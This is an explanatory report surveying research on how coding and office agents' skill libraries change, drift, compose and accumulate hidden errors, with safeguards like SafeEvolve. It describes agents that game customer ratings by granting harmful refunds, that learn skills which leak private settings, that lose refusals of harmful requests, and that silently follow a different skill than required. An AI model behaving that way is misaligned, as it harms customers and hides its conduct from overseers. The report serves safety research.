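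### The effect of one added rule

In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested edits more directly. They collected the revision histories of 3,159 public skills for coding agents and picked out rules that maintainers had added and that named a specific command, file or identifier. For each rule, a language model wrote a request that needed the rule but did not mention it. The researchers then compared how models behaved when given the old and new versions of the skill.

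| Setting | Measure | Change with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers from 16 models | The answer contains what the rule requires | +41 points |
| Four agents at work, skill already in the prompt | The agent takes the required action | +23 points |
| The same agents, loading the skill only if they choose to | The agent takes the required action | +12 points |
| Single answers to requests that do not need the rule, six models | The answer uses the command or name in the rule anyway | +2 to +6 points |

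The rules worked, and they mostly applied only where they should. Most of the benefit came from rules that gave the model information missing from the old version. Human judges, who did not know which version an agent had used, rated the finished work correct about 10 percentage points more often with the new version.

When agents had to load the skill themselves, their actions improved only about half as much. One reason was that the test software showed only the beginning and end of a long file, so agents that opened the new version saw the added rule about 70% of the time. A correction in the middle of a long skill may therefore reach fewer tasks than one near the top.

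Wang and colleagues also estimated that about 25% of later changes to files that an added rule could concern needed the rule, with a plausible range of 14% to 40%. For every 100 relevant requests, that suggests about 25 × 0.41 ≈ 10 more answers that follow the rule where they should, and between 75 × 0.02 ≈ 2 and 75 × 0.06 ≈ 5 more that use it unnecessarily. Unnecessary use is often harmless, as when an extra run of a test command takes a few seconds, but an unnecessary hold on a reminder costs the firm money.

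The rest of a skill seems fairly robust to edits. When a revision changed only explanatory prose or examples, four models' compliance with the existing rules changed by only 1.7 points. But compliance with the added rule fell in 5% of the combinations of rule and model. Some of these drops may be due to chance, since most models answered each request only five times per version.

These results are encouraging for simple instructions such as "run this command before you finish". They are weaker evidence about the rule on disputed invoices, which is both a prohibition and conditional. The sample contains relatively few rules of either kind, because the automatic check could grade only rules with a specific term to look for.

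### Libraries that drift through repeated edits

Edits that each solve a problem can still add up to a worse library. *SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a system where a strong model helps a weaker one. When the weaker model fails a task, the strong model attempts it too. A language model compares the two attempts and writes a rule, and the weaker model tries again with that rule. The system can revise the rule up to two times, and it saves a version only if the weaker model succeeds with it.

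Every saved rule has therefore worked at least once. Shi and colleagues still found three kinds of drift when the model that edits the library had no access to the reasons for earlier rules.

In case-specific drift, each edit fits a rule to the latest case. One rule about reading numbers from documents first required keeping units, after a case where the answer was "10 mg". A later edit required dropping units already given in the question, and another changed the rule again for currencies. Each edit was reasonable but could undo edits made for earlier cases.

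Skill bloat occurs when the library fills up with details of single cases. For spreadsheet tasks, the library grew to 50 rules, some tied to particular cells such as P6:Q6. When the editing model had access to the history, it merged the same kind of evidence into six rules about general operations, such as looking up a value.

In a destructive update, a new lesson overwrites an old one. For example, one rule explained how to calculate bonuses that depend on income bands. A later edit turned it into general advice to write code that runs, which solved the immediate problem but weakened the instructions for bonuses.

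The remedy was a log that records the reason for each edit and links the edit to the attempts that prompted it. With the log, the weaker model averaged 66.8% on five benchmarks with 38 rules in total, compared with 58.7% and 85 rules without it. The difference was under 2 points on three benchmarks, about 10 on spreadsheets and about 27 on a mathematics test. On the mathematics test, the library had four rules with the log and five without it, so bloat cannot explain the largest gap. Each score comes from a single evaluation run.

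The office agent could drift in the same way. After Harlow's dispute, its rule might change to hold back reminders. After a partial dispute, the rule might change to ask for the undisputed amount, and after an angry phone call, it might change to hold everything back again. Someone who read only the latest version would not know that an earlier version had handled partial disputes correctly.

### When the model changes

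A skill's effect can also change without anyone editing the skill, when the office replaces the model that uses it. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested skills that one model had built and other models then used unchanged. An automatic process produced one of these skills and kept improving it for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol answered 62.0% correctly without the skill and 13.6% with it.

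With the skill, 74.1% of the stronger model's responses still contained a correct answer somewhere, almost as many as without it. But the skill led the model to fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts, which the grader marked as wrong. Error messages and a chance to retry didn't help, because the worksheet raised no error. The same skill slightly improved Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 66.2% to 68.2%, so it does not harm strong models in general.

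Jin and colleagues also found a skill that contained a shortcut. One answer option appeared in 53 of the 124 questions in their mathematics test and was correct every time, and the skill included an instruction to choose it. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on those questions and fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71. Its overall accuracy improved greatly, even though it had learned nothing about mathematics that would help elsewhere. SKILL-KD used the same benchmark, also with 124 test questions, so part of its large gain there may come from the same pattern.

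Plain rules seem to transfer between models better than skills optimized for one model. In Wang and colleagues' study, older and newer models of the same family gained about equally from an added rule, and many of CLIPR's preference rules also worked with models that had not written them. A sentence about disputed invoices contains little that is specific to one model, whereas a long skill that an optimizer has adjusted to one model may contain a lot.

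### When skills meet other skills

Suppose the office installs a software vendor's bookkeeping skill that also covers late payments. The agent may now use that skill instead of its own and so stop applying the dispute rule, even though nobody has changed the rule.

In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens to coding agents, using 312 pairs of public skills that do the same job. Adding the second skill reduced use of the first by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for adding an unrelated skill. The agents completed just as many tasks, so an ordinary benchmark would not reveal the problem. In one run, the original skill prohibited any change to the project's version history. The agent used a similar skill instead, saved its work to that history, and did not mention which skill it had followed. When the second skill replaced the first,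 the agent's final reply named it in only 0.9% of runs.

Loading both skills does not solve the problem. In *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) put two skills for the same job in the prompt and told seven models to follow every rule in both. The models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when it was loaded alone, but on average only 61% or 62% of each skill's rules when both were loaded. The one direct contradiction in each pair explains little of the drop. In 45% to 78% of outputs, the model followed all the rules found only in one skill and none of those found only in the other. Adding an unrelated skill had no such effect.

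The main cause was the worked example in each skill. When both skills ended with the same example, which followed both sets of rules, one skill took over in only 1% to 15% of outputs. Telling the models which skill had priority did not bring the other skill's rules back. So if someone corrects a skill by adding the dispute rule but leaves in an example where the agent reminds everyone, the model may follow the example instead of the new rule.

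*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports more extreme failures with soft prompts, which are short blocks of trained numbers that developers put in front of a model's input. Each block was trained for one operation, such as shifting a row of digits to the left or swapping neighboring digits. The blocks worked well alone, but when a model had to apply two in a single call, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. It was at least 88.2% when each operation had a separate call.

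Some blocks could learn to work together, but only in particular combinations. When the researchers replaced one block in a combination with another that performed the same operation equally well alone, typical accuracy fell from 98.0% to 12.7% in one model and from 95.3% to 0.5% in another. When they repaired a failed combination by training a block on eight examples of it, that block typically performed its original operation correctly less than a quarter of the time. Retraining the block on its original task as well largely prevented this, but required twice as many examples.

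Soft prompts are trained numbers, so these findings concern lessons stored in weights. Whether replacements and repairs cause similar failures in libraries of text and code is untested, and the paper presents its results only as a reason to check. In the paper's small test of combining written instructions, 17 of 29 pairs worked about as well in one call as in two with the largest model. Most of those 17 pairs edited different parts of a record. In all six pairs where the order of the two edits mattered, the instructions still interfered with each other.

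### What makes a fix general

The first requirement is that later tasks call the changed function or load the changed skill. MEMO's merged corrections helped a robot with tasks that nobody had corrected, but only because the system retrieved those corrections for the new tasks.

A shared function also needs a stable interface, so that its callers can keep using it and interpreting its results as before. If send_reminder() can now skip a reminder, it has to report that in a form its callers can handle, and the program that counts reminders has to change too. *SkillScriptBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of making such edits. It gave four models skills that combine instructions with code, together with requests to repair or update them. The method finds the code that a request concerns, follows the calls into and out of it, and allows edits only there. It also rejects edits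 that fail its interface checks. With this method, the models' success rate at repairing faulty skills rose from 54.8% to 76.7%, and they damaged fewer skills that had nothing wrong with them. The method also updates the instructions to match the code, so limiting the edits explains only part of the improvement.

A general fix also needs to state which cases it covers. In the example with 60 reminders, an exception for undisputed amounts would have saved two of the six tasks that the fix broke. The other four need better data, because rewording the fix can't help if the accounting system still shows a dispute that ended last month.

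Finally, someone has to test cases that already worked. A test using only disputed invoices would show that the fix corrected 16 of 20 failures, but it would miss all six regressions. If the office also reran ten of the 40 working cases at random, it would still miss all six about 15% of the time. For a written skill, the sample should include tasks that seem unrelated, since its description can affect those too. The office should also repeat the tests when it changes the model or installs another skill for the same job.

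## How hidden errors are saved and reused

A library spreads a mistake by the same route as a fix. Suppose the office switches to new accounting software, and the invoices it imports from the old system have no field for disputes. The first time the agent chases one of these invoices, send_reminder() crashes. The agent repairs it like this:

```python
def send_reminder(invoice):
    if invoice.get("disputed", False):
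        return "Not sent: the customer disputes this invoice."
    send_email(invoice["customer"], reminder_text(invoice))
```

When the field is missing, the default value "False" makes the function treat the invoice as undisputed. The function passes its two tests, one with a disputed invoice and one with an undisputed invoice, because both invoices have the field. The agent then writes more billing skills, for month-end statements, late fees and debt collection, and all of them call send_reminder(). A customer who disputes an imported invoice can now get an unwanted reminder from any of them. The crash that would have led someone to the missing data no longer happens.

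The fourth premise is that people can find and undo such faults before they cause much harm. Reuse makes that harder, and agents do reuse skills across tasks. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026), an agent learning to use the image editor GIMP built a library of 27 skills, and 43.3% of its recorded skill calls fetched a skill created on another task. It isn't clear from the logs how often the agent followed those skills.

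Agents also copy errors from their own past work. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, gave three agents a store of past solutions to consult. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, even when the stored answer was wrong. The table shows how often the agents succeeded under different rules for adding solutions to the store.

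| What the agent added | Questions about health records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every solution | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Solutions that an automatic evaluator approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Solutions that matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

An agent that stored every solution did worse than one that stored no new ones. On the driving task, the same was true of an agent that stored only the solutions its automatic evaluator approved, because the evaluator approved too many bad ones. The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and stored whole solutions instead of skills.

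### Four kinds of hidden error

Agents usually save a skill after it passes a test of task success, but that test can miss several kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Example in the office | Why the skill still looks successful |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | The function treats a missing dispute field as "no dispute" | Every test invoice has the field |
| Wrong scope | The agent applies a 30-day payment term to public bodies that have 60 days | The term was right for the customers it learned from |
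| Rewarded shortcut | The agent waives late fees for anyone who complains | Customers give it high ratings |
| Unsafe step in a useful procedure | A skill for sending invoices to the accountant also shares the whole customer folder | The accountant gets the invoices |

Documented coding errors resemble the one in send_reminder(). *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) examines a skill for building servers that let AI agents use an application's functions. On one task, the agent loaded a document through one database connection and then searched for it through another. On a second task, the agent's own test passed, but it ended by forcing the server to stop, so it never checked whether the server would shut down by itself when the user disconnected. An independent check found that the server did not. A third task failed in both ways. The agent had followed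 the same incomplete skill on all three tasks.

Scope errors often come from a missing exception. In *EVISKILL* (2026), an agent had to clean up a music library but keep any album the user had liked or downloaded. Its saved rule checked only for downloads, so the agent removed albums the user had liked but not downloaded. It repeated the mistake in the next round of learning because it was still using the rule.

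A skill that works in one field can also fail in another. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data. The tool had a fixed list of details to remove, such as names and phone numbers. The agent later used it unchanged on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could help someone identify the patients.

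These errors need different remedies. A better test would catch the missing dispute field, and a clearer statement of scope would help with the medical records. For a rewarded shortcut, more testing against the same score makes things worse, because the shortcut earns the score. Deleting a skill because of one unsafe step also removes everything useful in it.

### Learning the wrong lesson from good ratings

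Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's own learning leads to harmful behavior that nobody intended. They looked for it in four parts of an agent that can change.

| What changes | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| The model's weights, through training on tasks it generates itself | Every model they compared became less safe |
| Memory, through strategies drawn from past work | A coding agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
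| Tools, through writing and reusing code | On average, 65.5% of the reuse tests ended unsafely |
| Workflow, through automatic changes to the order and number of steps | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

After three rounds of collecting strategies in its memory, the coding agent carried out 20.6% of harmful requests, up from 0.6%. This is surprising because the strategies were only for fixing ordinary software bugs.

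Rewarded shortcuts also appeared in memory. In one simulation, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and stored the ratings it received. It behaved safely until about round 60, so a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Shortly before its behavior changed, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

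A larger test used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of actions and ratings, followed by a new request. In 71.8% of cases on average, models made the choice that had earned high ratings but was bad for the customer or the business. Without the history, no model made that choice. The researchers wrote the histories by hand to make that choice look attractive, so the result doesn't show how often such misleading histories arise.

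*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) repeated this test with 11 newer models. In customer service, ten of the 11 made the harmful choice in 90% or 100% of cases. In finance, the models' rates ranged from 0% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never made the harmful choice in any of the four fields. The difference between models suggests that the history alone does not determine the outcome.

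A written warning helps somewhat. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories only as reference and decide for themselves, which reduced harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. In the newer test, a reminder eliminated harmful choices in sales for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but in customer service the ten affected models still made them in at least 70% of cases. Each field had only about ten cases, too few for small differences to mean much, but these differences are large.

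In the office, a customer's thank-you note is therefore risky evidence about how to handle invoices. An agent that learns from such notes could start forgiving debts, even if every entry in its memory accurately records a satisfied customer.

### Tools that cause harm on their second use

To test tool reuse, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write and save a tool. In the second task, a particular security weakness could do damage. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an ordinary archive and later use it on an archive from an untrusted source.

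The eight models ended the second task unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases. (Only GPT-4o reached 76%, though the paper's introduction implies that several models did.) The average was 65.5%, made up of 34.5% in which the stored tool was itself flawed and 31.0% in which the tool was sound but the agent skipped a check that the new situation required. So even a perfect review of every tool when the agent saved it would have caught only slightly more than half of the unsafe outcomes.

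The paper proposes a check for each of these causes. An automatic scan would look for weaknesses before a tool enters the library, and a language model would reassess the tool's safety before each use in a new setting. Shao and colleagues did not test either check.

Liu and colleagues measured reuse again with their 11 models, also on 25 cases. The unsafe share ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and averaged about 43%. That is lower than the earlier average, but the models differ and the procedure may too, so the drop is weak evidence of progress. The report also gives a rate of zero before agents could build a library, but this comparison is not very informative because the measure counts only cases where the agent reuses a stored tool.

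They then reminded ten of the models to treat stored tools as potentially unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe reuse without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 16% |
| Grok 4 | 48% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 40% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 52% |
| Average of all ten | 43.2% | 35.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro accounts for half of the total improvement. Kimi K2's increase could be chance, because it amounts to three cases, each worth 4 percentage points. An office could not rely on a reminder to make up for faulty tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had ignored every misleading rating, was no safer with the reminder.

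### From one unsafe task to a later ordinary one

In these experiments, the second task was itself risky. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked in *Practice Makes Unsafe* whether a saved skill can cause harm on a task that would otherwise be safe. They use the term "skill misevolution" for cases where an agent saves an unsafe procedure as a skill and later causes harm by following it on an ordinary task.

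The process has to pass three gates.

1. **Writing.** The agent, or the method that updates its library, saves a skill that contains an unsafe procedure.
2. **Retrieving.** The agent loads that skill on a later task.
3. **Following.** The agent carries out the unsafe part.

A single harm rate can't show at which stage a fault was stopped. A library full of unsafe skills that the agent never loads has the same harm rate as a library with no unsafe skills, but a small change in how the agent retrieves skills could make the first library dangerous.

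The experiment had 25 sequences of 21 tasks, 525 in total. In each sequence, three unsafe tasks alternated with three related ordinary ones until the agent had done nine of each. The library changed after every three tasks. The sequence ended with three more ordinary tasks in a new session, during which the library stayed fixed.

The unsafe tasks combined useful computer work with something harmful. Some gave a harmful procedure a harmless name, and others gave a routine job more access to data than it needed. In a third group, the harm came from a long chain of steps, and a later ordinary task would need only some of them. In each case, the agent could learn the useful part without retaining the distinction that made it safe.

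Before each task, the researchers cleared everything but the library, including files, running programs and chat history. For the final three tasks, they copied the skill files to a fresh installation so that no other stored data carried over. An agent without a library had already done these three tasks safely, so any harm caused by an agent with a library had to come from the skill files, not from a leftover file or an old message.

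Mao and colleagues tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw), each with five methods for updating a library. They also tested Hermes with its own built-in method, for a total of 21 combinations.

| Gate | How the researchers checked it | Combinations that passed through it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A language model rated each saved skill for unsafe content | 21 of 21 |
| Retrieving | A log recorded which skills the agent loaded in the new session | 19 of 21 |
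| Following | A language model judged whether the agent had caused harm in the new session | 15 of 21 |

How often agents caused harm depended heavily on the update method. With EvoSkill, they caused harm on 25.3% to 30.7% of the final tasks. With SkillOpt, every agent ended up with unsafe skills, but none caused harm in the new session. With AutoSkill, the harm rate varied by agent, from 14.7% with OpenClaw to 29.3% with Codex.

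Ordinary performance figures would not have revealed the problem. Learning helped the agent complete more ordinary tasks during the learning phase in 15 of the 21 combinations, but it also made the agent more likely to complete harmful tasks in 17 of the 21. One agent learned a setup routine that also sent private settings to an outside address. Weeks of normal use might have passed before anyone noticed, because the setup itself worked.

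Reading the files might not have revealed it either. A language model rated how legitimate the unsafe skills looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Skills from AutoSkill and SkillsVote averaged about 4, meaning they would look legitimate to anyone except a reviewer thinking about security. Readable skills may therefore be hard to check, but no human reviewers tried to find the unsafe steps under realistic conditions, so it's unclear how many they would miss.

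### Where the harm came from

The researchers also ran a version in which they replaced every unsafe task with an ordinary one. Average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, and the agents completed about as many tasks, so nearly all the harm came from learning on tasks that were already unsafe. An office agent whose users never ask for anything harmful is closer to this version. But the judges looked only for the particular harm planned for each sequence, so they would not have counted an innocent coding error, such as a wrong assumption about a missing field.

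In a test of two combinations, harm in the new session rose from 16.0% with no unsafe tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine, so most of the increase came with the first three. When the unsafe tasks came first, the agent also caused harm on 40.7% of the ordinary tasks in the learning phase, compared with 19.8% when the unsafe tasks came last, probably because more ordinary tasks came after the agent had learned the bad skill. Including ordinary tasks in the same update did not weaken what the agent learned from the unsafe ones.

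The exact rates are less reliable than the pattern. Claude Code with AutoSkill caused harm on 16.0% of the final tasks in the main experiment and 34.7% in this one, apparently with the tasks in the same order. The 16.0% starting point is also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where agents without a library caused almost no harm.

All four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the study compares agent software and update methods but does not test whether a stronger or more careful model would reject the unsafe skills. Half of the learning tasks were deliberately unsafe, a far higher share than most users would request. The use of automated judges for nearly every decision is the smallest concern. Three people labeled 450 of the runs, and the two automated judges of harm each agreed with the majority about 93% of the time, while pairs of people agreed with each other 93.8%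 of the time. The second judge found later harm in 14 combinations, compared with 15 for the first.

### How quickly one bad skill adds up

The number of repeats depends on how often the agent passes the last two gates. If it retrieves a faulty skill on 35% of later tasks and follows the fault in 60% of those, then 100 tasks produce

$$100 \times 0.35 \times 0.60 = 21$$

repeats. Each task has a 21% chance of a repeat, so the chance of getting through ten tasks without one is 0.79¹⁰, or about 9%. If someone notices the fault after 20 tasks, the agent will already have repeated it about four times. Halving either rate halves the number of repeats. A reminder to treat skills with caution can at most lower the second rate, while better retrieval lowers the first.

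Mao and colleagues report similar figures for OpenClaw. Averaged over two update methods, it retrieved an unsafe skill on 35.3% of the final tasks and caused harm on 21.3%. Some harm occurred without any recorded retrieval, so dividing the second figure by the first does not give the rate at which OpenClaw followed unsafe skills. With EvoSkill, for example, it caused harm on 28.0% of the tasks but retrieved an unsafe skill on only 25.3%.

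When an error is in code, the model has no chance to ignore it, because the computer runs the faulty line every time a program calls send_reminder(). The error matters only when a customer disputes an imported invoice. If 2% of invoices are both imported and disputed, and the billing skills send 500 reminders a month, ten customers a month get a reminder in error. Those reminders may come from four different skills, and the person answering the complaints may see each one as an isolated mistake.

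### Checking skills when they are written and retrieved

Mao and colleagues also built SafeEvolve, a safeguard that acts at two points. It relies on each skill's lineage, a record of where the skill came from, how it was revised and how its later uses turned out.

When the update method proposes a new or revised skill, SafeEvolve proceeds as follows:

1. A language model called the critic reads the skill and its lineage, gives it a risk score between 0 and 1, and marks any unsafe passages.
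2. A second model call deletes those passages or narrows a rule that is too general. It may not add anything, not even a warning.
3. The critic scores the edited version, and the system can go through a second round of editing.
4. The edited skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise the original enters the library with the critic's findings attached.

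On later tasks, SafeEvolve ranks skills by how useful they have been and how risky they seem. When a task ends in harm, it counts the harm against every skill the agent retrieved. It removes a skill from the library after two harmful uses or if the skill's risk score reaches 0.6.

The researchers tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw with AutoSkill and EvoSkill and compared it with other safeguards, such as SecureClaw, which tightens the agent's settings according to fixed rules. The "usefulness only" version could also remove skills but had no information about safety. The figures are for the new session.

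| Safeguard | Tasks where the agent retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve cut harm by about four-fifths, but it also made the agent less useful in the new session, probably because deleting an unsafe step sometimes removed something that later tasks needed. SafeEvolve-UP addresses this by rerunning a few ordinary tasks with the edited skill and rejecting the edit if the results get worse. It also suspends doubtful skills before removing them permanently. These changes recovered most of the lost usefulness but allowed slightly more harm.

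SafeEvolve compares less favorably with SecureClaw. Across the 150 tasks behind the percentages, SafeEvolve had six harmful outcomes and SecureClaw had seven, but the agent completed far more of its work with SecureClaw. Removing skills based on usefulness alone also prevented most of the harm on average, but the results differed between the two update methods. With EvoSkill, harm fell from 28.0% to zero. With AutoSkill, it rose slightly, from 14.7% to 16.0%, while SafeEvolve reduced it to 6.7%. Selecting skills by usefulness can't be expected to remove those that are both useful and harmful.

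SafeEvolve's clearest advantage is that the agent retrieved far fewer unsafe skills. An unsafe skill that the agent keeps retrieving could cause harm on a later task, even if another safeguard has blocked it so far. The removal rule seems to matter most for this reduction. With the rule on, the agent never again retrieved any of the 169 skills that had reached two harmful uses. With the rule off, it retrieved 144 of 150 such skills again.

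SafeEvolve needs information about which tasks ended in harm, and this is difficult for the office to provide. In the experiment, a judge knew what kind of harm to look for. When the agent sends a wrong reminder, the customer may complain by phone, pay without comment or switch to another business. The office can count only the complaints, and only if someone links them to the skill. A critic that looks for security risks would also have no reason to flag the word "False" in send_reminder().

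### Errors that outlive the original skill

Whether deleting a faulty skill fixes the problem depends on how later skills came to rely on it.

| How a later billing skill relates to send_reminder() | If someone corrects send_reminder() | If someone deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| It calls the function | The later skill works correctly | The later skill stops with an error |
| It contains a copy of the code | The fault remains | The fault remains |
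| The agent derived it from records of tasks that used the function | The fault remains | The fault remains |

An inherited error is hardest to notice when the agent derives a new skill from records of its work, because the new skill may share no code with the old one. Suppose the agent reviews six months of its own work to find better ways of chasing late payers. The records show that it sent reminders for imported invoices every two weeks, with no sign of a dispute, so it saves a rule that imported invoices need no dispute check. Fixing send_reminder() will not remove this rule. The rule also looks better supported than the original error because it is based on hundreds of completed tasks.

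Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. A faulty rule influences what the agent does, the agent's actions go into the record, and the agent later infers a new faulty rule from the record. They give a lower bound for the chance that a single round of rule-writing adds a faulty rule to the library:

$$P \ge q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

Here q is the chance that the agent works from records of tasks in which it was shown a faulty rule, α is the chance that it then writes a faulty rule, and η is the chance that the system stores that rule. If these are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, their product is 0.06, so 50 rounds would add about three faulty rules. α does not show whether the old rule caused the new fault, so some of these rules might have been faulty anyway.

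Deleting the first faulty rule does not change the old records or any skills already derived from them. To reduce q, someone has to exclude the affected records as well. A stricter review of new rules reduces η. Neither is possible without knowing which rules the agent loaded for each task.

Wang and colleagues tested a more radical solution in which the agent keeps its records but no rules. For each task, it either consults the relevant records directly or uses them to write advice that it deletes afterward. The table compares this with a version that saved the advice for later tasks. ALFWorld is a simulated household, and WebShop is a simulated online store.

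| Model and test | Success when the agent deleted its advice | Success when it kept its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

The weaker model gained the most on both tests. Across nine combinations of model and test, agents succeeded 53.5% of the time when they stored only raw records and 49.0% when they stored only rules. Inherited errors may explain part of the difference, but so could vague or irrelevant rules. The direct evidence for inheritance is a statistical link between earlier and later faulty rules. Records can also carry errors, so deleting the rules removes only one of the ways errors are passed on.

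This result counts against using libraries. Advice that the agent deletes after each task cannot mislead it later, though deletion also prevents anyone from reviewing and correcting that advice. However, the experiment concerned rules that agents inferred from their own work, whereas the ban on reminders during a dispute came from a person who still wants it to apply. An office could keep its users' corrections and let the agent's own conclusions expire.

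*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, describes the evidence on cleaning up derived skills as sparse. It notes that most work concerns keeping bad entries out or blocking them when the agent tries to use them. Attackers can also plant harmful entries, which can persist and spread in the same way as innocent errors. The survey points out that it is harder to show that a fault is gone than to show that it exists. One wrong reminder proves that the fault exists, but to show that it is gone, the office has to check every skill, copy and record through which it could return, and then check again after the agent has resumed learning.

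## How people inspect, test and undo changes to a library

Because send_reminder() is a file, anyone who reads code can open it and look for the faulty default. Finding the fault and undoing it in time depends on four separate abilities, which the word "inspectable" covers without distinguishing them.

| Ability | Question in the office | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | What does this entry mean? | Access to the file and enough knowledge to understand it |
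| Predicting | What will the agent do differently because of it? | Test runs with and without the entry |
| Tracing | Which entry led to the reminder that Harlow received? | A record of what the agent loaded and did |
| Restoring | How does the office get back to where it was? | Old versions of the files, and a way to deal with what the agent has already done |

### Entries that are easy to read and hard to predict

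Suppose the agent proposes this skill, and the clerk reads it before it enters the library:

```
Chasing a late invoice
1. Look up the invoice and check whether the customer disputes it.
2. If there is a dispute, do not send a reminder.
3. If there is no dispute, call send_reminder().
4. Record the outcome in the customer's file.
```

The clerk understands all four lines of the new skill and approves it. None of them tells the agent not to report disputes. Until now, the agent has ended each of these jobs by telling the clerk about anything unusual, without being asked. With the new skill, it stops after step 4, so the clerk no longer hears about disputes and nobody answers the customers who raised them.

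*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. A coding skill ended with a step for committing and documenting the work, and the agent stopped after that step. Without the skill, the same agent went on to validate its work, which it needed to do to pass the test. The paper compares only one run with the skill and one without it, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

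Better descriptions would help readers somewhat. In *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, Wen (2026) searched 878 cybersecurity skills for four things that tell a reader what to expect: what the skill works from, what it produces, its limits, and an example. Only 19.0% showed signs of an example, and 2.3% showed signs of all four. But even a complete description leaves the agent a lot of freedom. In *OpenSkillEval*, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to analyze a task for longer than other agents before opening a skill, so it may already have had a plan when it read the instructions.

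### Tracing a bad action to an entry

Suppose the log shows that the agent loaded the late-payment skill, the vendor's bookkeeping skill and the user's notes before it emailed Harlow. Any of the three could have led to the email, or the agent could have ignored them all. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) counted failures after agents had read the skill intended for the task, and notes that such counts do not identify the cause.

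The office can get better evidence by repeating the task with and without a suspected entry. If the agent sends the reminder in eight of ten runs with the entry and in one of ten without it, the entry is very probably responsible. These runs need a test copy of the office's systems so that the reminders don't reach Harlow.

### A study of people revising skills

In *SKILLLENS*, Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested whether better tools help people with this work. They first interviewed five people who create or maintain skills. The interviewees' main difficulty was working out which failures mattered, what had caused them, and whether an edit had broken something else, rather than editing the text itself.

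Their tool, SkillLens, links four views:

1. A performance view compares two versions of a set of skills on the same test cases and lists the cases that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.
2. A summary view groups these cases by the skills the agent used. A language model suggests explanations, which the user can correct or reject.
3. A context view shows a single case in detail, with both answers, the changed text and the agent's actions. It distinguishes between a skill that the agent loaded and one that it carried out.
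4. In a refinement view, the user states a hypothesis, edits the skill and reruns some or all of the cases. The user then accepts the edit, rejects it or marks the evidence as insufficient.

Twenty people with relevant experience took part in the study. Ten used SkillLens and ten used ordinary tools. Everyone received eight versions of a web-search skill and the results on 100 questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They had 40 minutes to choose a change in the results, explain it, revise the skill, test the revision in several runs, and decide whether to keep it. The group with ordinary tools had the same material in tables and raw records, along with a chat assistant.

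| Measure | SkillLens | Ordinary tools |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Median time for those who finished | 26 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Top score for the quality of their evidence | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Highly confident that the evidence supported their explanation | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average usability score, out of 100 | 70.0 | 47.25 |

People using SkillLens differed most clearly from the comparison group in how they decided whether to keep a revision. When a revision fixed the case they had chosen, they also checked whether other cases had improved or become worse. Several people in the comparison group kept a revision because it had improved one or a few cases, even though a larger group of errors remained. Some also took one good rerun as proof of their explanation when other explanations still fit the evidence.

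The tools probably encouraged this. SkillLens shows gains and losses together, while someone with tables and raw records has to search for the cases that got worse. When a chosen case now works, it is also easy to conclude that the change helped, even though an agent sometimes succeeds by chance. But the study compared two complete sets of tools, so it can't show which feature made the difference.

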